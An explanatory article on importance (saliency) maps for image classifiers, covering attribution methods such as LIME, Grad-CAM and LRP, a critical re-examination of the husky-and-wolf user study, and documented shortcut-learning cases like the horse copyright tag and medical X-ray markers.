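# Why people visualise the input features behind an image classifier's prediction: debugging, persuasion and learning

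## What an importance map is and why people want one

An importance map is a picture that shows how much each part of an image influenced an image classifier's output. An image classifier is a trained model that gives each of several classes, such as "wolf" and "husky", a score and assigns the image to one of them. Researchers also call the map a saliency map or heatmap, and they call the procedure that computes it an attribution method. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) describes attribution methods as the backbone of visual explanation in computer vision.

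Developers want these maps to help them find faults in a classifier, organisations that deploy one want to convince users to rely on it, and students and scientists want to learn from it about the things in the images. The same map can serve one of these purposes and undermine another.

### What held-out accuracy leaves out

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for a colour picture, and returns one number per class, the class score. A last step called the softmax usually turns the scores $S_c$ into probabilities,

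$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{S_k}},$$

which are positive and add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. No programmer writes down the rule that leads from pixels to scores. Developers supply images with labels attached, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights until the predictions fit the labels.

To test a model on images it wasn't trained on, developers set some labelled images aside before training. The share of these that the trained model classifies correctly is its held-out accuracy. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained a network on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its first choice was wrong on 39.7% of the held-out photographs, a competitive result at the time.

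Held-out accuracy can expose a model that has merely memorised its training images, but not one that relies on a spurious correlation, which is a link between a cue and a label that holds in the training data but not in the setting where the classifier will be used. The training and held-out images normally come from the same collection, so any accident of collecting that tied the cue to the label in the first group also tied them in the second. Suppose that every wolf in the collection stands in snow and no husky does. If one classifier learns to use the animal's head and another learns to use the white ground, and both learn their cue well, they will give the same answer to every held-out photograph and have the same accuracy. Testing them on more photographs from the same source would not reveal the difference.

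*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) says that "shortcut" (roughly, spurious) features give good results on the training set and on a test set from the same distribution, but poor results elsewhere. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that developers who choose between models by average accuracy therefore overestimate how well their choice will generalise. One of its examples is a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture.

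A classifier's accuracy can be much higher on held-out data than on new data from another source. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a text classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts but 57.3% on a fresh set of web pages about the same two subjects, where guessing would give 50%. This was partly because of the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion but appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. When the researchers removed many such words and retrained, held-out accuracy fell to 88.6% while accuracy on the web pages rose to 69.0%, so choosing between the two models by held-out accuracy would have selected the one that did worse on the web pages.

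The same problem occurs with photographs. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses on the top 250 image-search results for each. The network classified held-out images from the same search engine well. But 78% of the doctors in the results were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and the network had learned to use face and hairstyle to tell them apart. It misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors.

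New images that lack the cue would reveal such a fault directly. In *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022) observe that shortcuts often come to light only on real-world data without the same correlation. But it is hard to collect that data on purpose without already suspecting the cue. Training methods that discourage shortcuts do not by themselves show which cues a trained model uses, as *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes. An importance map is appealing mostly because it needs only the classifier and an image already to hand.

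### Three ways to compute a map

An attribution method takes a trained classifier, an image and a class, and assigns a number to each pixel or region. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) sorts these methods into three families: those that hide or alter parts of the input, those that take gradients of the class score, and those that weight the network's internal feature maps.

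**Hiding parts of the image.** In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a classifier was identifying the object in a photograph or only using its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian dog with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top prediction became "tennis ball". Later methods hide other kinds of regions. LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues, greys out superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, and treats each one as a single feature.

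In an invented example, a classifier gives a photograph of a wolf in snow a wolf score of 0.90. The score falls to 0.30 when the snow is hidden and to 0.85 when the wolf's head is hidden. Each region's importance is the drop in score, so the snow gets 0.60 and the head 0.05, and a map would show the snow as bright and the head as dim. The example is based on a well-known experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to rely on snow.

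The prediction was right, so no accuracy figure would have revealed the problem. The map is alarming because the viewer knows that an animal's species does not depend on the ground it stands on. A viewer who didn't know this would not see the bright patch as a problem.

Those two numbers also leave several questions unanswered. The score might depend on the snow's whiteness, its texture or its position at the bottom of the frame, and the map would look the same in each case. The low figure for the head does not prove that the classifier ignores the animal, because the body may carry the same information, so that hiding either one alone changes little. Ribeiro and colleagues had this problem with decision trees, where changing one feature at a time often had no effect on the prediction. Covering a region also adds a grey patch to the picture, and the score may respond to the patch as well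 as to the loss of what it covers. Finally, some properties belong to the whole picture. A classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", an example from the LIME paper, does not depend on the presence or absence of any one region.

**Gradients of the score.** Imagine first a classifier so simple that its score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, $S_c(I) = w_c^{T} I + b_c$. The size of each weight is then the importance of that pixel. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but close to one particular image $I_0$ it behaves approximately like one, and the weights of the approximation are the derivatives

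$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative, kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel, and displayed the result as a picture. A pixel is bright if a tiny change to it would move the score a lot. The map takes very little computation, because one backward pass through the network, of the kind used in training, gives the values for all pixels at once.

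A gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change, so it can miss an important feature. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, defined an explanation as the gradient of a class probability and described where it fails. Where the probability is at its maximum, the gradient is zero, even for a feature that decides the class. Hiding the snow could thus lower the wolf score by 0.60 while dimming it slightly has no effect. Integrated Gradients tries to avoid this problem by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image, which removes some of the speckle that raw gradients produce.

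**Weighting feature maps.** A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which produces feature maps: small grids whose cells record how strongly some learned pattern is present at each place. Grad-CAM, the best-known method of this family, works on the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are things like object parts. It first asks how much the class score $S_c$ (before the softmax) would change with each feature map $A_k$, averaging the gradient over the map's cells, numbered $u=1$ to $Z$:

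$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u=1}^{Z} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(u)}.$$

It then adds the feature maps together with these weights and replaces negative totals with zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains:

$$L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A_k\Big).$$

Grad-CAM maps distinguish classes well. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that an older gradient method, Guided Backpropagation, gave nearly identical pictures for the two classes, whereas the Grad-CAM map for "cat" covered only the cat. The maps are also coarse. On the networks they used, the grid had 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretches to the size of the image. Stretching the grid assumes that each cell depends only on the pixels directly beneath it, but *FAME* (2026) shows that in deeper networks a cell depends on a much larger area, so a highlight over the wolf's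 head may be partly due to the snow around it.

The divisions between families are not strict. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) cites a result by Agarwal and colleagues that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME give the same explanation on average if both use the same random noise. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) reports that vision transformers, a newer design than convolutional networks, have prompted methods that build maps from the network's attention weights.

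Different methods often mark different places for the same prediction. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with maps made by hiding patches of 2,510 photographs, and found a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would mean the same ordering of regions. The correlation for Guided Backpropagation was 0.168. They took this as evidence that Grad-CAM was the more faithful method, and by this measure it was, but 0.254 is still low. Someone with two maps that disagree needs to know which one to believe.

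Faithfulness is the degree to which a map shows what the classifier used, and an unfaithful map can still look convincing. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) cites a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that some methods produce similar maps even after the model's parameters are randomised. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) concludes that gradient and feature-map methods are good for quick inspection, but that testing what a model relies on requires changing the input and observing the output. For a firmer check, experimenters train a classifier to rely on a spurious cue, called a planted fault, so that they know what a faithful map should mark.

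### Who looks at the map, and what for

In the introduction to the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation depends on how well the machine performs compared with people. Where AI is significantly weaker than people, as it then was at answering questions about pictures, explanations should reveal how it fails so that researchers know what to work on. Where it is on a par with people, as in image classification with enough training data, explanations should give users appropriate trust. Where it is stronger, as in chess or Go, people could learn from its explanations how to make better decisions.

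One of the paper's own examples does not fit this scheme. The doctor-and-nurse model was an image classifier, which ought to put it in the middle stage, yet the researchers used maps to find a fault in it. A classifier can perform as well as people on average and still fail on female doctors. It seems better to separate the uses by who is looking at the map and what they have to decide.

Developers and auditors use importance maps to find faults in a classifier, and they can change the classifier or stop its release. If the map highlights the snow, they should collect photographs of wolves on grass and huskies in snow, retrain, and test again. They succeed if they identify the faults the classifier has without reporting faults it lacks, since a false alarm leads them to repair something that works.

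The oldest motive in the work on deep networks is to understand how they operate. Zeiler and Fergus wrote that without this understanding, improving the networks comes down to trial and error. Simonyan and colleagues wanted to understand which aspects of visual appearance a network had captured. Their paper doesn't discuss persuading or teaching users. As a practical application, they located objects by drawing boxes around the bright areas of their maps, and they entered a localisation contest with this method. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but the winner had trained on the objects' locations and they had not.

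People still often grade maps by localisation, which is how well they pick out the object in the image, but this can mislead someone looking for faults in a classifier. A method that outlined the animal in every photograph would score very well, yet it would hide the classifier's dependence on snow.

An importance map can help convince users, who see a classifier's prediction but cannot alter the classifier, to trust it. Ribeiro and colleagues note that people will not use a model if they do not trust it or its predictions, and they distinguish these two kinds of trust. Trusting a prediction means being willing to act on it, as a doctor might act on a diagnosis of flu after seeing that the patient's sneezing and headache counted towards it and the absence of fatigue counted against it. Trusting a model means expecting it to behave reasonably once deployed. One explanation may be enough for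 someone to trust a prediction, but trusting a model requires many explanations, from well-chosen cases, because a map that marks the wolf's head in one photograph does not guarantee that the classifier will rely on the head in the next.

For either decision, the aim is for the user to accept the classifier's answer when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Persuading the user to accept more answers can fall well short of that. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a classifier makes 100 predictions and 80 are right. Without maps, a user accepts 64 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. With maps, the same user accepts 72 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones. Acceptance has risen from 72 to 88, but the number of good decisions, counting each right answer accepted and each wrong answer rejected, is 76 both times. The user now rejects 8 fewer right answers but accepts 8 more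 wrong ones, and accepting wrong answers is called overreliance. If the classifier is screening for a disease, whether this change is an improvement depends on which mistake does more harm.

Asking users how much they trust the system would not reveal this. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of importance maps and counted only measured performance, because ratings and performance can differ. She notes that maps often raised reported trust without improving the joint performance of person and classifier. Some maps improved performance, but they commonly had no effect or even reduced it. Benefits were also rarer when people had to judge the image than when they had to judge the classifier, which is discouraging for this use in particular.

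Trainees and scientists use importance maps to learn from the classifier, hoping to improve their own skill or their theory of the subject. A trainee has learned something if they later do better on new cases without the map. Improvement while the map is visible is weaker evidence of learning, because it may come from the classifier's help.

Baehrens and colleagues intended this use from the start. They began by complaining that a black box can predict well without showing why. Their main application was in chemistry, where experts must decide how to modify a promising drug compound. They trained a classifier on 2,000 compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations in DNA, describing each one by counts of 142 molecular substructures. They then computed gradients for 4,512 other compounds and ranked the substructures by average gradient. Nine of the ten that chemists already knew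 to cause mutations came near the top, and the five known to counteract them came close to the bottom, with a mean rank of 138. They concluded that chemists could have discovered this from the gradients. The gradients also reflected a known exception, that steroids are immune to one of the harmful substructures, and suggested a second that, as far as they knew, the pharmaceutical literature had not yet discussed.

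They also warned that the gradients explain the model, "which in turn may or may not capture the true situation", and this applies to images as well. A map that exposes a false rule, such as identifying wolves by the snow around them, helps a developer but misleads a trainee who takes it as a lesson. Even when the classifier is accurate and the map is faithful, the learner still has much to work out, because, as Müller observes, a map can show where the relevant information lies but not what the classifier does with it. For example, a bright spot on a wolf's muzzle does not show a student whether to look at its length, its colour or the set of the jaw.

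## The husky-and-wolf experiment

The best-known evidence that importance maps can expose a faulty classifier is a small study in the 2016 paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues built a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without maps and then with them, and asked each time whether the students trusted the classifier.

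### How LIME computes a map

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It is "model-agnostic" because it uses only the classifier's input images and output scores, and "local" because it explains one prediction at a time. For each prediction, LIME fits a much simpler model that a person can interpret directly. This model only has to approximate the classifier's scores for altered versions of that one image.

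1. LIME divides the image into $d$ superpixels. A list $z'$ of $d$ ones and zeros then describes any altered version of the image, with 1 for a visible superpixel and 0 for a hidden one.
2. It makes many altered versions at random. For each, it draws how many superpixels to keep, then which ones, and greys out the rest.
3. It runs the classifier on every version and records the score for the class in question.
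4. It gives each version a weight, which is larger the closer the version is to the original image.
5. It fits a linear model to the scores, with one coefficient per superpixel and at most $K$ coefficients that are not zero.
6. It highlights the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

Formally, the explanation of an image $x$ is the linear model $g$ that gives the smallest value of

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\Pi_x)+\Omega(g),$$

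where $f$ is the classifier's score for the class. The first term measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\Pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\Pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2,\qquad \Pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $z$ is the altered image that the list $z'$ describes, $D$ is its distance from the original, and $\sigma$, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The second term, $\Omega(g)$, keeps the explanation short because it is zero if $g$ uses at most $K$ superpixels and infinite otherwise. Trying every set of $K$ superpixels would take too long, so LIME chooses them with the Lasso, a kind of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits their coefficients by least squares.

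If the photograph in the earlier invented example of a wolf in snow had only three superpixels (the snow, the wolf's head and its body), hiding different combinations of them would give eight versions, including the original. In this example, a version's weight halves with each superpixel hidden.

| Visible superpixels | Wolf score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| snow, head, body | 0.90 | 1 |
| snow, head | 0.85 | 0.5 |
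| snow, body | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| head, body | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| snow | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| head | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| body | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| none | 0.00 | 0.125 |

With a constant term added, the linear model that fits these scores best is

$$g(z')=0.089+0.600\,z'_{\text{snow}}+0.117\,z'_{\text{head}}+0.117\,z'_{\text{body}}.$$

Hiding the head alone lowers the score by only 0.05, because the body carries nearly the same information. LIME gives the head a weight more than twice as large, because some versions of the photograph also hide the body, and in those the head raises the score by 0.25. This is the advantage of hiding random subsets of regions over hiding one region at a time. A linear model cannot represent "either the head or the body will do", so it splits the effect between them, and it predicts 0.92 for the whole photograph instead of 0.90. If $K$ were 1, the map would show only the snow, and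 the viewer would not learn that the animal affected the score.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tried the method on Inception, Google's deep network for recognising many kinds of object. For a photograph containing an acoustic guitar, its top three classes were electric guitar (probability 0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). With $K$ set to 10, the map for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard. The researchers wrote that such an explanation increases trust in the classifier even when its top answer is wrong, because the mistake looks reasonable. The husky map in the same paper is meant to lower trust.

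LIME's user has to choose several settings, which can matter a great deal. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) gives a usual kernel width of 0.25 and two common ways to measure distance. With the cosine distance between the lists of ones and zeros, the paper's formula gives a version with half its superpixels hidden about half the weight of the original. With ordinary Euclidean distance, hiding a single superpixel already cuts the weight to about 0.0003. The explanation therefore draws on heavily masked pictures when the user chooses cosine distance, while using Euclidean distance comes close to hiding one superpixel at a time.

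The colour used to hide the patches also matters. The 2016 paper describes greying them out, but Sokol and Flach describe a version of LIME that fills each patch with its own average colour. They point out that a patch of even colour, which is common in backgrounds, then hardly changes. Snow, for example, would stay close to white, so a classifier that relies on pale ground would still detect it, and the map would understate how much the snow counted.

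They demonstrated a related problem on a photograph that a later version of Inception classed as an Eskimo dog with 83% probability. When they filled all but one of its 11 superpixels with average colours, the probability was still 77%, because the edges between the patches preserved much of the picture. When they used black instead, the network's top two predictions became chihuahua and Siberian husky. In the average-colour version, leaving a second superpixel visible raised the probability of "Eskimo dog" by only four percentage points, although LIME had given that superpixel a coefficient of 0.3. The coefficients therefore don't reliably predict what happens when someone hides or reveals a patch.

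### What the students saw and answered

The husky-and-wolf classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Its features came from the first max-pooling layer of Inception. A layer this early in a network detects simple local patterns, such as edges and patches of colour, and records their positions in the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues trained the regression on 20 photographs, picked by hand so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did.

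The classifier then labelled 60 more photographs. It predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise. The animal's colour, position and pose made no difference.

The 27 students had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, because the task required some familiarity with spurious correlations. Each saw the classifier's predictions for ten new photographs, split evenly between huskies and wolves. The classifier got eight right, but labelled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. The students were asked whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME's maps and answered the same questions again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether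 each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The two rows measure different things. After seeing the maps, 25 of the 27 students mentioned snow and 3 trusted the classifier, so at least one student must have mentioned snow and still trusted the classifier.

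### Could the changes be due to chance?

Because the same students answered twice, the evidence is how many changed their minds and in which direction. The paper gives only the totals, but these leave few possibilities. The number of students who trusted the classifier fell by seven. If $b$ students came to trust it after seeing the maps, then $7+b$ must have stopped trusting it. Only three trusted it at the end, so $b$ is at most 3. Similarly, at most two students can have mentioned snow the first time but not the second.

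An exact sign test sets aside everyone whose answer stayed the same. It asks how often a split at least this uneven would occur if each of the $n$ students who changed were equally likely to change in either direction:

$$p=2\sum_{i=0}^{b}\binom{n}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{n}.$$

The table gives the result for every pairing of answers that the published totals allow.

| Change | Students who changed this way | Students who changed the opposite way | $p$ |
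|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped trusting | 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| | 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| | 9 | 2 | 0.065 |
| | 10 | 3 | 0.092 |
| Began to mention snow | 13 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| | 14 | 1 | 0.001 |
| | 15 | 2 | 0.002 |

The rise in mentions of snow is significant however the students' before and after answers are paired. The fall in trust is significant at the usual 0.05 level only if at most one student switched to trusting the classifier. That seems likely, since a map full of snow gives few people a reason to start trusting it, but we would need the individual answers to confirm it.

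### What the answers leave open

A small $p$-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the change, but something other than the maps could have caused it. The students had more time with the photographs on the second round, and by then they expected to be asked how the algorithm worked. Some of the 15 who had not mentioned snow might have spotted it on a second look without any map. To test this, the researchers would have needed a second group that saw the plain photographs twice, or saw them with meaningless maps. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) later reported a husky-and-wolf study with a no-map baseline and a meaningless map, in which three attribution methods beat the baseline.

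A second look at the ten photographs could well have been enough to find the rule. The classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow and "husky" when there wasn't, so its only two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Twelve students worked this out from the photographs alone. A developer with a real classifier may have thousands of correct predictions to look through and no pair of mistakes that makes the rule so clear.

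The fault was also easy to describe, because snow is visible, has an everyday name and fills a large part of the picture. If the classifier had relied on a slight difference in contrast between two cameras, a map could have marked the right area and the students might still not have been able to say what it showed. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) similarly notes that it is unclear whether the result would carry over from a two-class model with an obvious bias to a deep network with many classes.

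For anyone who wants to use maps to find faults, the most serious gap is that the students judged only a bad classifier, so the more suspicious they became, the better the result looked. If the researchers had also shown a sound classifier, and its maps had reduced the number of students who trusted it from 20 to 13 (invented numbers), the fall of seven in the real experiment would look like a general loss of confidence. Maps often have some bright patches in the background, and students who have just taken a course on spurious correlations may be quick to object to them. In the paper's text experiments, people chose between a better and a worse classifier, but the husky study had no such comparison, so its rate of false alarms is unknown.

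Ribeiro and colleagues were open about much of this. They said they had made the classifier bad on purpose, to find out whether the students would notice, and they acknowledged that the sample was small. They also reported that every student who suggested snow before seeing the maps had suggested other patterns too, and that the students were much more certain afterwards that snow was the deciding factor. They still concluded that the experiment "demonstrates the utility of explaining individual predictions" for knowing when and why not to trust a classifier, which is a little too strong. The study gives good evidence that people trained in machine learning name an obvious planted fault more often after seeing maps of it, and weaker evidence that they trust the classifier less. It did not test whether maps help people tell good classifiers from bad ones.

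### How the story changed in retelling

Many later accounts leave out that the fault was deliberate. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, quotes a 2017 article by Evgeniy Nikolaychuk in which a neural network simply "learned" that wolves stand on snow and dogs on grass, and corrects him using the LIME paper. The essay is mainly about a much older story, in which an army network that was supposed to detect tanks had learned to recognise the weather. The essay's author found dozens of versions of that story, which disagree about almost every detail, and no original source. The husky experiment did take place, but the version in which the fault was accidental is no better documented than the tank story.

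Academic papers have made the same kind of mistake. *A survey of Identification and mitigation of Machine Learning algorithmic biases* (2022) presents the experiment as a typical example of undesired bias, in which a neural network relied on snow despite its "reasonable accuracy". The LIME paper reports no accuracy for this classifier, only that eight of the ten predictions shown to the students were correct. The researchers had put that set of ten together for the experiment.

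Calling the classifier a neural network is easier to excuse. Inception, a deep network, supplied the features, and Ribeiro and colleagues themselves refer at one point to what "the neural network was using". Even *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* calls the classifier a neural network while correcting the other error. But Ribeiro and colleagues trained only the logistic regression on wolves and huskies, using 20 examples. The experiment doesn't show whether a deep network trained on thousands of varied photographs would make the same mistake.

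*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* correctly describes the bias as intentional but says that the students first saw ten incorrect predictions. Ten incorrect predictions would have given them good reason to distrust the classifier before they saw any maps, and it would be hard to explain why 10 of them trusted it.

These errors matter because an accidental failure would be evidence of how real classifiers go wrong, whereas this fault was planted and can only show whether people notice it. The husky example therefore doesn't support the claim that image classifiers tend to rely on backgrounds.

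### A student reproduction

For a bachelor's thesis at Utrecht University, *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, van Busschbach (2023) rebuilt the classifier and the maps but did not repeat the study with people. The original photographs were not available, so van Busschbach used 30 from Google Images, 20 for training and 10 for testing. Again, there was snow in the lower half of every wolf picture and none in the husky pictures. The classifier was a logistic regression on raw pixel colours rather than Inception's features.

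This classifier got 7 of the 10 test photographs right, even though they had the same bias as the training set. Random guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time, so the classifier may not have learned the snow rule properly. The original classifier's makers reported that it followed the rule consistently on 60 photographs.

For a wolf in snow, the map highlighted mostly white patches in the lower half of the picture, along with one of the wolf's legs. Van Busschbach suggests that the leg mattered because most of the training wolves had something brown there. For a husky in snow that the classifier mistook for a wolf, the map again highlighted snow, but also a white patch in the upper left corner. Van Busschbach concludes that these two maps are consistent with the original result.

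The map for a husky without snow was blank. Greying out parts of the picture never added any white, so the classifier predicted "husky" for every altered version, and the linear model had no differences to fit. This was partly because the thesis recorded only the predicted label. The probabilities, which logistic regression also supplies, would probably have varied between versions and given the map some content. Still, the blank map illustrates a general limit of LIME. The method tests the effect of removing parts of an image, so it cannot highlight the absence of snow as the reason for a "husky" prediction.

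The maps also changed with the settings. Different random seeds produced slightly different maps from the same photograph, even with 5,000 altered versions, although Ribeiro and colleagues had described their method as fairly robust to sampling noise. Using fewer altered versions also changed the map, as did hiding patches with black instead of grey. Snow was still recognisable as the cue in each case, but van Busschbach warns that a subtler bias might not be.

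Some of this instability may come from the thesis's own program. According to the thesis, the program weighted each altered image by its distance from the original. That would give the most heavily altered images the most influence, the reverse of how LIME is meant to work. The thesis also explained just three photographs, and its classifier may have been guessing. It is therefore modest support for the claim that LIME can reveal a snow cue, and it does not replicate the students' answers from 2016.

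## Using maps to find and repair faults in real classifiers

In the husky study, the researchers deliberately built a fault into their classifier, so they knew what was wrong with it. Developers who inspect a real classifier don't know whether it has a fault. An importance map can lead them to suspect that the classifier relies on a particular cue, but to test this they have to change the images and see how the predictions respond.

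### From a suspicious map to a tested fault

A thorough search for faults has seven steps:

1. Choose the images at random or by a fixed rule, so that a few striking maps don't decide the outcome. Include correct predictions, since a spurious cue often leads to the right answer.
2. Compute the maps and look for bright areas that should not matter for the class.
3. State a hypothesis that names the cue, such as "the classifier recognises wolves by white ground".
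4. Remove the cue from images that have it, and add it to images that lack it.
5. Measure how the class scores and the predictions change.
6. Repair the training data or the training method, and retrain.
7. Test the new classifier on images from another source.

Most of the published cases below leave out at least one of these steps.

A map alone cannot confirm that a classifier relies on a suspected cue, because the map may be unfaithful, and even a faithful map marks a place without showing which property of that place matters. Editing the image tests the suspicion directly. Removing the cue shows whether the prediction depends on it in images that have it, and adding the cue shows whether it can produce the prediction in images of something else. The results can differ. If the horse alone is enough for a "horse" prediction, removing a telltale label changes little, but adding the label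 to a picture of a car might still make the classifier predict "horse".

Because any edit damages the picture a little, developers should also cover an irrelevant patch of the same size. If $x_{\text{cue}}$ is the image with the cue covered and $x_{\text{other}}$ is the image with the irrelevant patch covered, the effect of the cue on the probability of class $c$ is

$$\Delta_c = P_c(x_{\text{other}}) - P_c(x_{\text{cue}}).$$

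Suppose covering the label lowers the probability of "horse" from 0.90 to 0.40, while covering a patch of grass lowers it to 0.85 (invented numbers). Then the label accounts for 0.45 of the 0.50 drop, and the effect of covering any part of the image accounts for the other 0.05.

### The tag on the horse photographs

Researchers made both kinds of edit in the real case of the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions.) One classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of many small patches, and the other was a deep network. Both did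 very well on the benchmark's test photographs of horses.

The researchers computed their maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the pixels. LRP starts at the output and works backwards. Each neuron $j$ has a share $R_j$ of the score, and LRP passes this share down to the neurons $i$ that fed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j .$$

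The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel values add up to the score. The user has to choose between several versions of this rule.

The maps highlighted the horse and its rider for the deep network, but for the Fisher vector classifier they highlighted the lower left corner of some pictures, where a tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one. According to the preprint *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), nobody had noticed this in almost a decade of work with the benchmark.

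When the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell considerably. The deep network's score hardly changed, so the horses were evidently still recognisable. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". These tests are much better evidence than the maps alone that the classifier relied on the tag, although the tag cannot explain all of its success, since four-fifths of the horse pictures had none. According to the preprint, the same classifier had a similar fault with ships, which it recognised mostly by the water in the lower half of the picture.

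### Medical images

Medical collections are prone to this kind of fault because hospitals mark, photograph and select their images differently. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) cites two earlier cases with chest X-rays. Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that a pneumonia network could identify which hospital system a scan came from, for example by a metal token, and that it did poorly on scans from new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found in 2021 that a network trained to detect COVID-19 used text markers on the scans. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a 2026 review, still lists hospital identifiers and scanner properties among the cues that medical classifiers exploit.

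Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, recreated the shortage of COVID-19 scans early in the pandemic. They combined 2,597 older scans without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with a newer public collection of 342 positive and 193 negative scans. Their classifier used image features from PubMedCLIP, a model trained to match medical pictures with captions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative scans, was 88.6%.

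The classifier labelled every NIH test scan correctly, but it called 10 of the 25 negative test scans from the newer collection (40%) positive. Although 25 scans is a small sample, nobody could use such a classifier for diagnosis.

To look for a cause, the researchers examined which scans PubMedCLIP treated as similar. The model turns a scan $x$ into a list of numbers $\Phi(x)$, and the similarity of two scans is the dot product of their lists:

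$$y=\langle \Phi(x),\Phi(x')\rangle=\sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x').$$

An extension of LRP called BiLRP divides this similarity among pairs of patches, one from each scan. For pairs of COVID-19 scans, it highlighted printed annotations on both scans. The maps required no information about where a scan came from. A developer with that information could have found the high error rate without a map by calculating accuracy separately for each source. But this would not have identified the text as the problem, because the two collections may differ in many other ways.

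In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks to tell melanomas from harmless moles in skin images. The average area under the curve (AUC) was 85%, meaning that a network gave a random melanoma a higher melanoma score than a random mole 85% of the time. They computed maps with Grad-CAM and with Kernel SHAP, a method that estimates each region's average contribution over many combinations of visible regions. In one example, a network with an AUC of 85% misclassified a melanoma as a mole with a confidence of 0.996, and its maps highlighted the dark corners of the photograph. Another network with the same AUC gave the right answer in the paper's example.

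Young and colleagues concluded that the first network had learned a spurious correlation. They may well be right, but they did not test whether cropping or recolouring the dark corners changed the prediction, so the corners' role remains a hypothesis. They also acknowledged that most of their maps gave no clear clinical information. For one mole that all 30 networks misclassified, the Grad-CAM highlight covered almost the whole mole.

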